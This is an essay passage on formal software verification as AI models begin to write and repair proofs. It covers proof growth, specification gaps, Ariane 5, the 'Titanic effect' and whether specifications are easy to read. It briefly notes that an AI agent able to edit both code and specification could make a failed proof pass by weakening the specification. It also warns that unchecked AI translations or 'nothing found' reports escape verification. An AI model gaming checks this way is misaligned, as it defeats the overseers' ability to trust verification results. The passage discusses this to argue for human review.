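The size of the specification matters too. Daniel Matichuk, Toby Murray and colleagues (2015) studied thousands of lemmas from large Isabelle projects, including seL4, and found that the length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of its statement, counting the definitions the statement depends on. Doubling the size of a statement would therefore make its proof about four times as long.

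AI may soon make proofs easy to repair, as the model-written optimisations in the Lean port of CompCert suggest. A programmer using such a model may not need to know how the old proof worked, because a change that violates a proved property will make the proof fail.

The programmer still needs to know which properties matter. Fonseca and colleagues altered IronFleet so that it could carry out the same request twice, and it still passed verification because the specification did not forbid this. De Millo and colleagues had warned that comparing a program with its specification is worthwhile only if people derive the two independently. An agent that can edit both the program and the specification can make a failed proof pass by weakening the specification, so someone has to review every change to the specification, even when nobody reads the proof.

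### Noticing when an assumption fails

A program can also become unsafe without any change to its code. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4. Engineers had left one conversion to a 16-bit number unprotected because the value could not get too large on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and the value no longer fit in 16 bits.

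Nobody had formally verified this software, but a proof could have relied on the same limit. The defender of verifiers observed in 1979 that a correctness theorem states such limits as conditions on the program's input, and that a program can test its input before proceeding. That would work for a number that is too large, but not for assumptions that a program cannot test, such as how a processor's cache behaves, or for those that nobody thought to write down.

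Confidence in a proof can make such failures worse, because people who believe a system can't fail remove its safeguards. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, who made no special provision for run-time errors because verified programs should not have any. A proof is a good reason to drop some tests of the proved code, but not to drop monitoring, backups or tests of the whole system, which guard against events the theorem doesn't cover.

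### Are specifications easier to read than code?

If people stop reading code and proofs, much depends on how well they read specifications. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, de Moura calls this reading a "human contract" that no automation can remove, and says that learning to read formal specifications is much easier than learning to write them. He gives no data, but some exists for other formal languages.

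In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Ben Greenman, Sam Saarinen and colleagues tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic, a notation for describing how a system behaves over time. Participants made more errors translating English into the logic than the reverse, which supports de Moura, but they also misread formulas. A typical trap is the rule "if there is a request, a reply eventually follows", which covers only requests made at the first moment unless the formula begins with "always".

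Reading a specification may be no easier than reading the same amount of code. Colin Snook and Rachel Harrison (2004) found little difference between how well people understood a specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and how well they understood a Java program that implemented it. If so, reading the specification instead of the code or proof saves effort mainly because the specification is shorter, and how much shorter varies a great deal. The Riemann hypothesis takes one short statement, while seL4's abstract specification is more than half as long as its C code.

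Comprehension tests also leave out the hardest part of the job, noticing what is missing from a specification. The 1979 letters give the example of a verified program that sends out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody specified that it shouldn't. A reader can understand every line of such a specification and still approve it. Even experts who are looking for errors miss some, as Browning and colleagues found with their theorem statements.

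Models are good at finding these errors, so it would be wasteful not to use them. But De Moura objects to people reading an AI's plain-language translation instead of the formal statement. Any mistake in the translation then occurs where correctness matters most, and a dishonest author could exploit it.

Other kinds of help require much less trust. If a model claims that a specification permits a cheque for $0.00, it can supply an input that produces one, and a person can confirm the problem. If it claims that a complicated statement implies a simpler one, a kernel can check the proof. But if it reports that it found nothing wrong, there is nothing to check, and even good models miss some errors. A reader who relies on that report is again trusting an AI system's unchecked judgement, and the proof checker was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.
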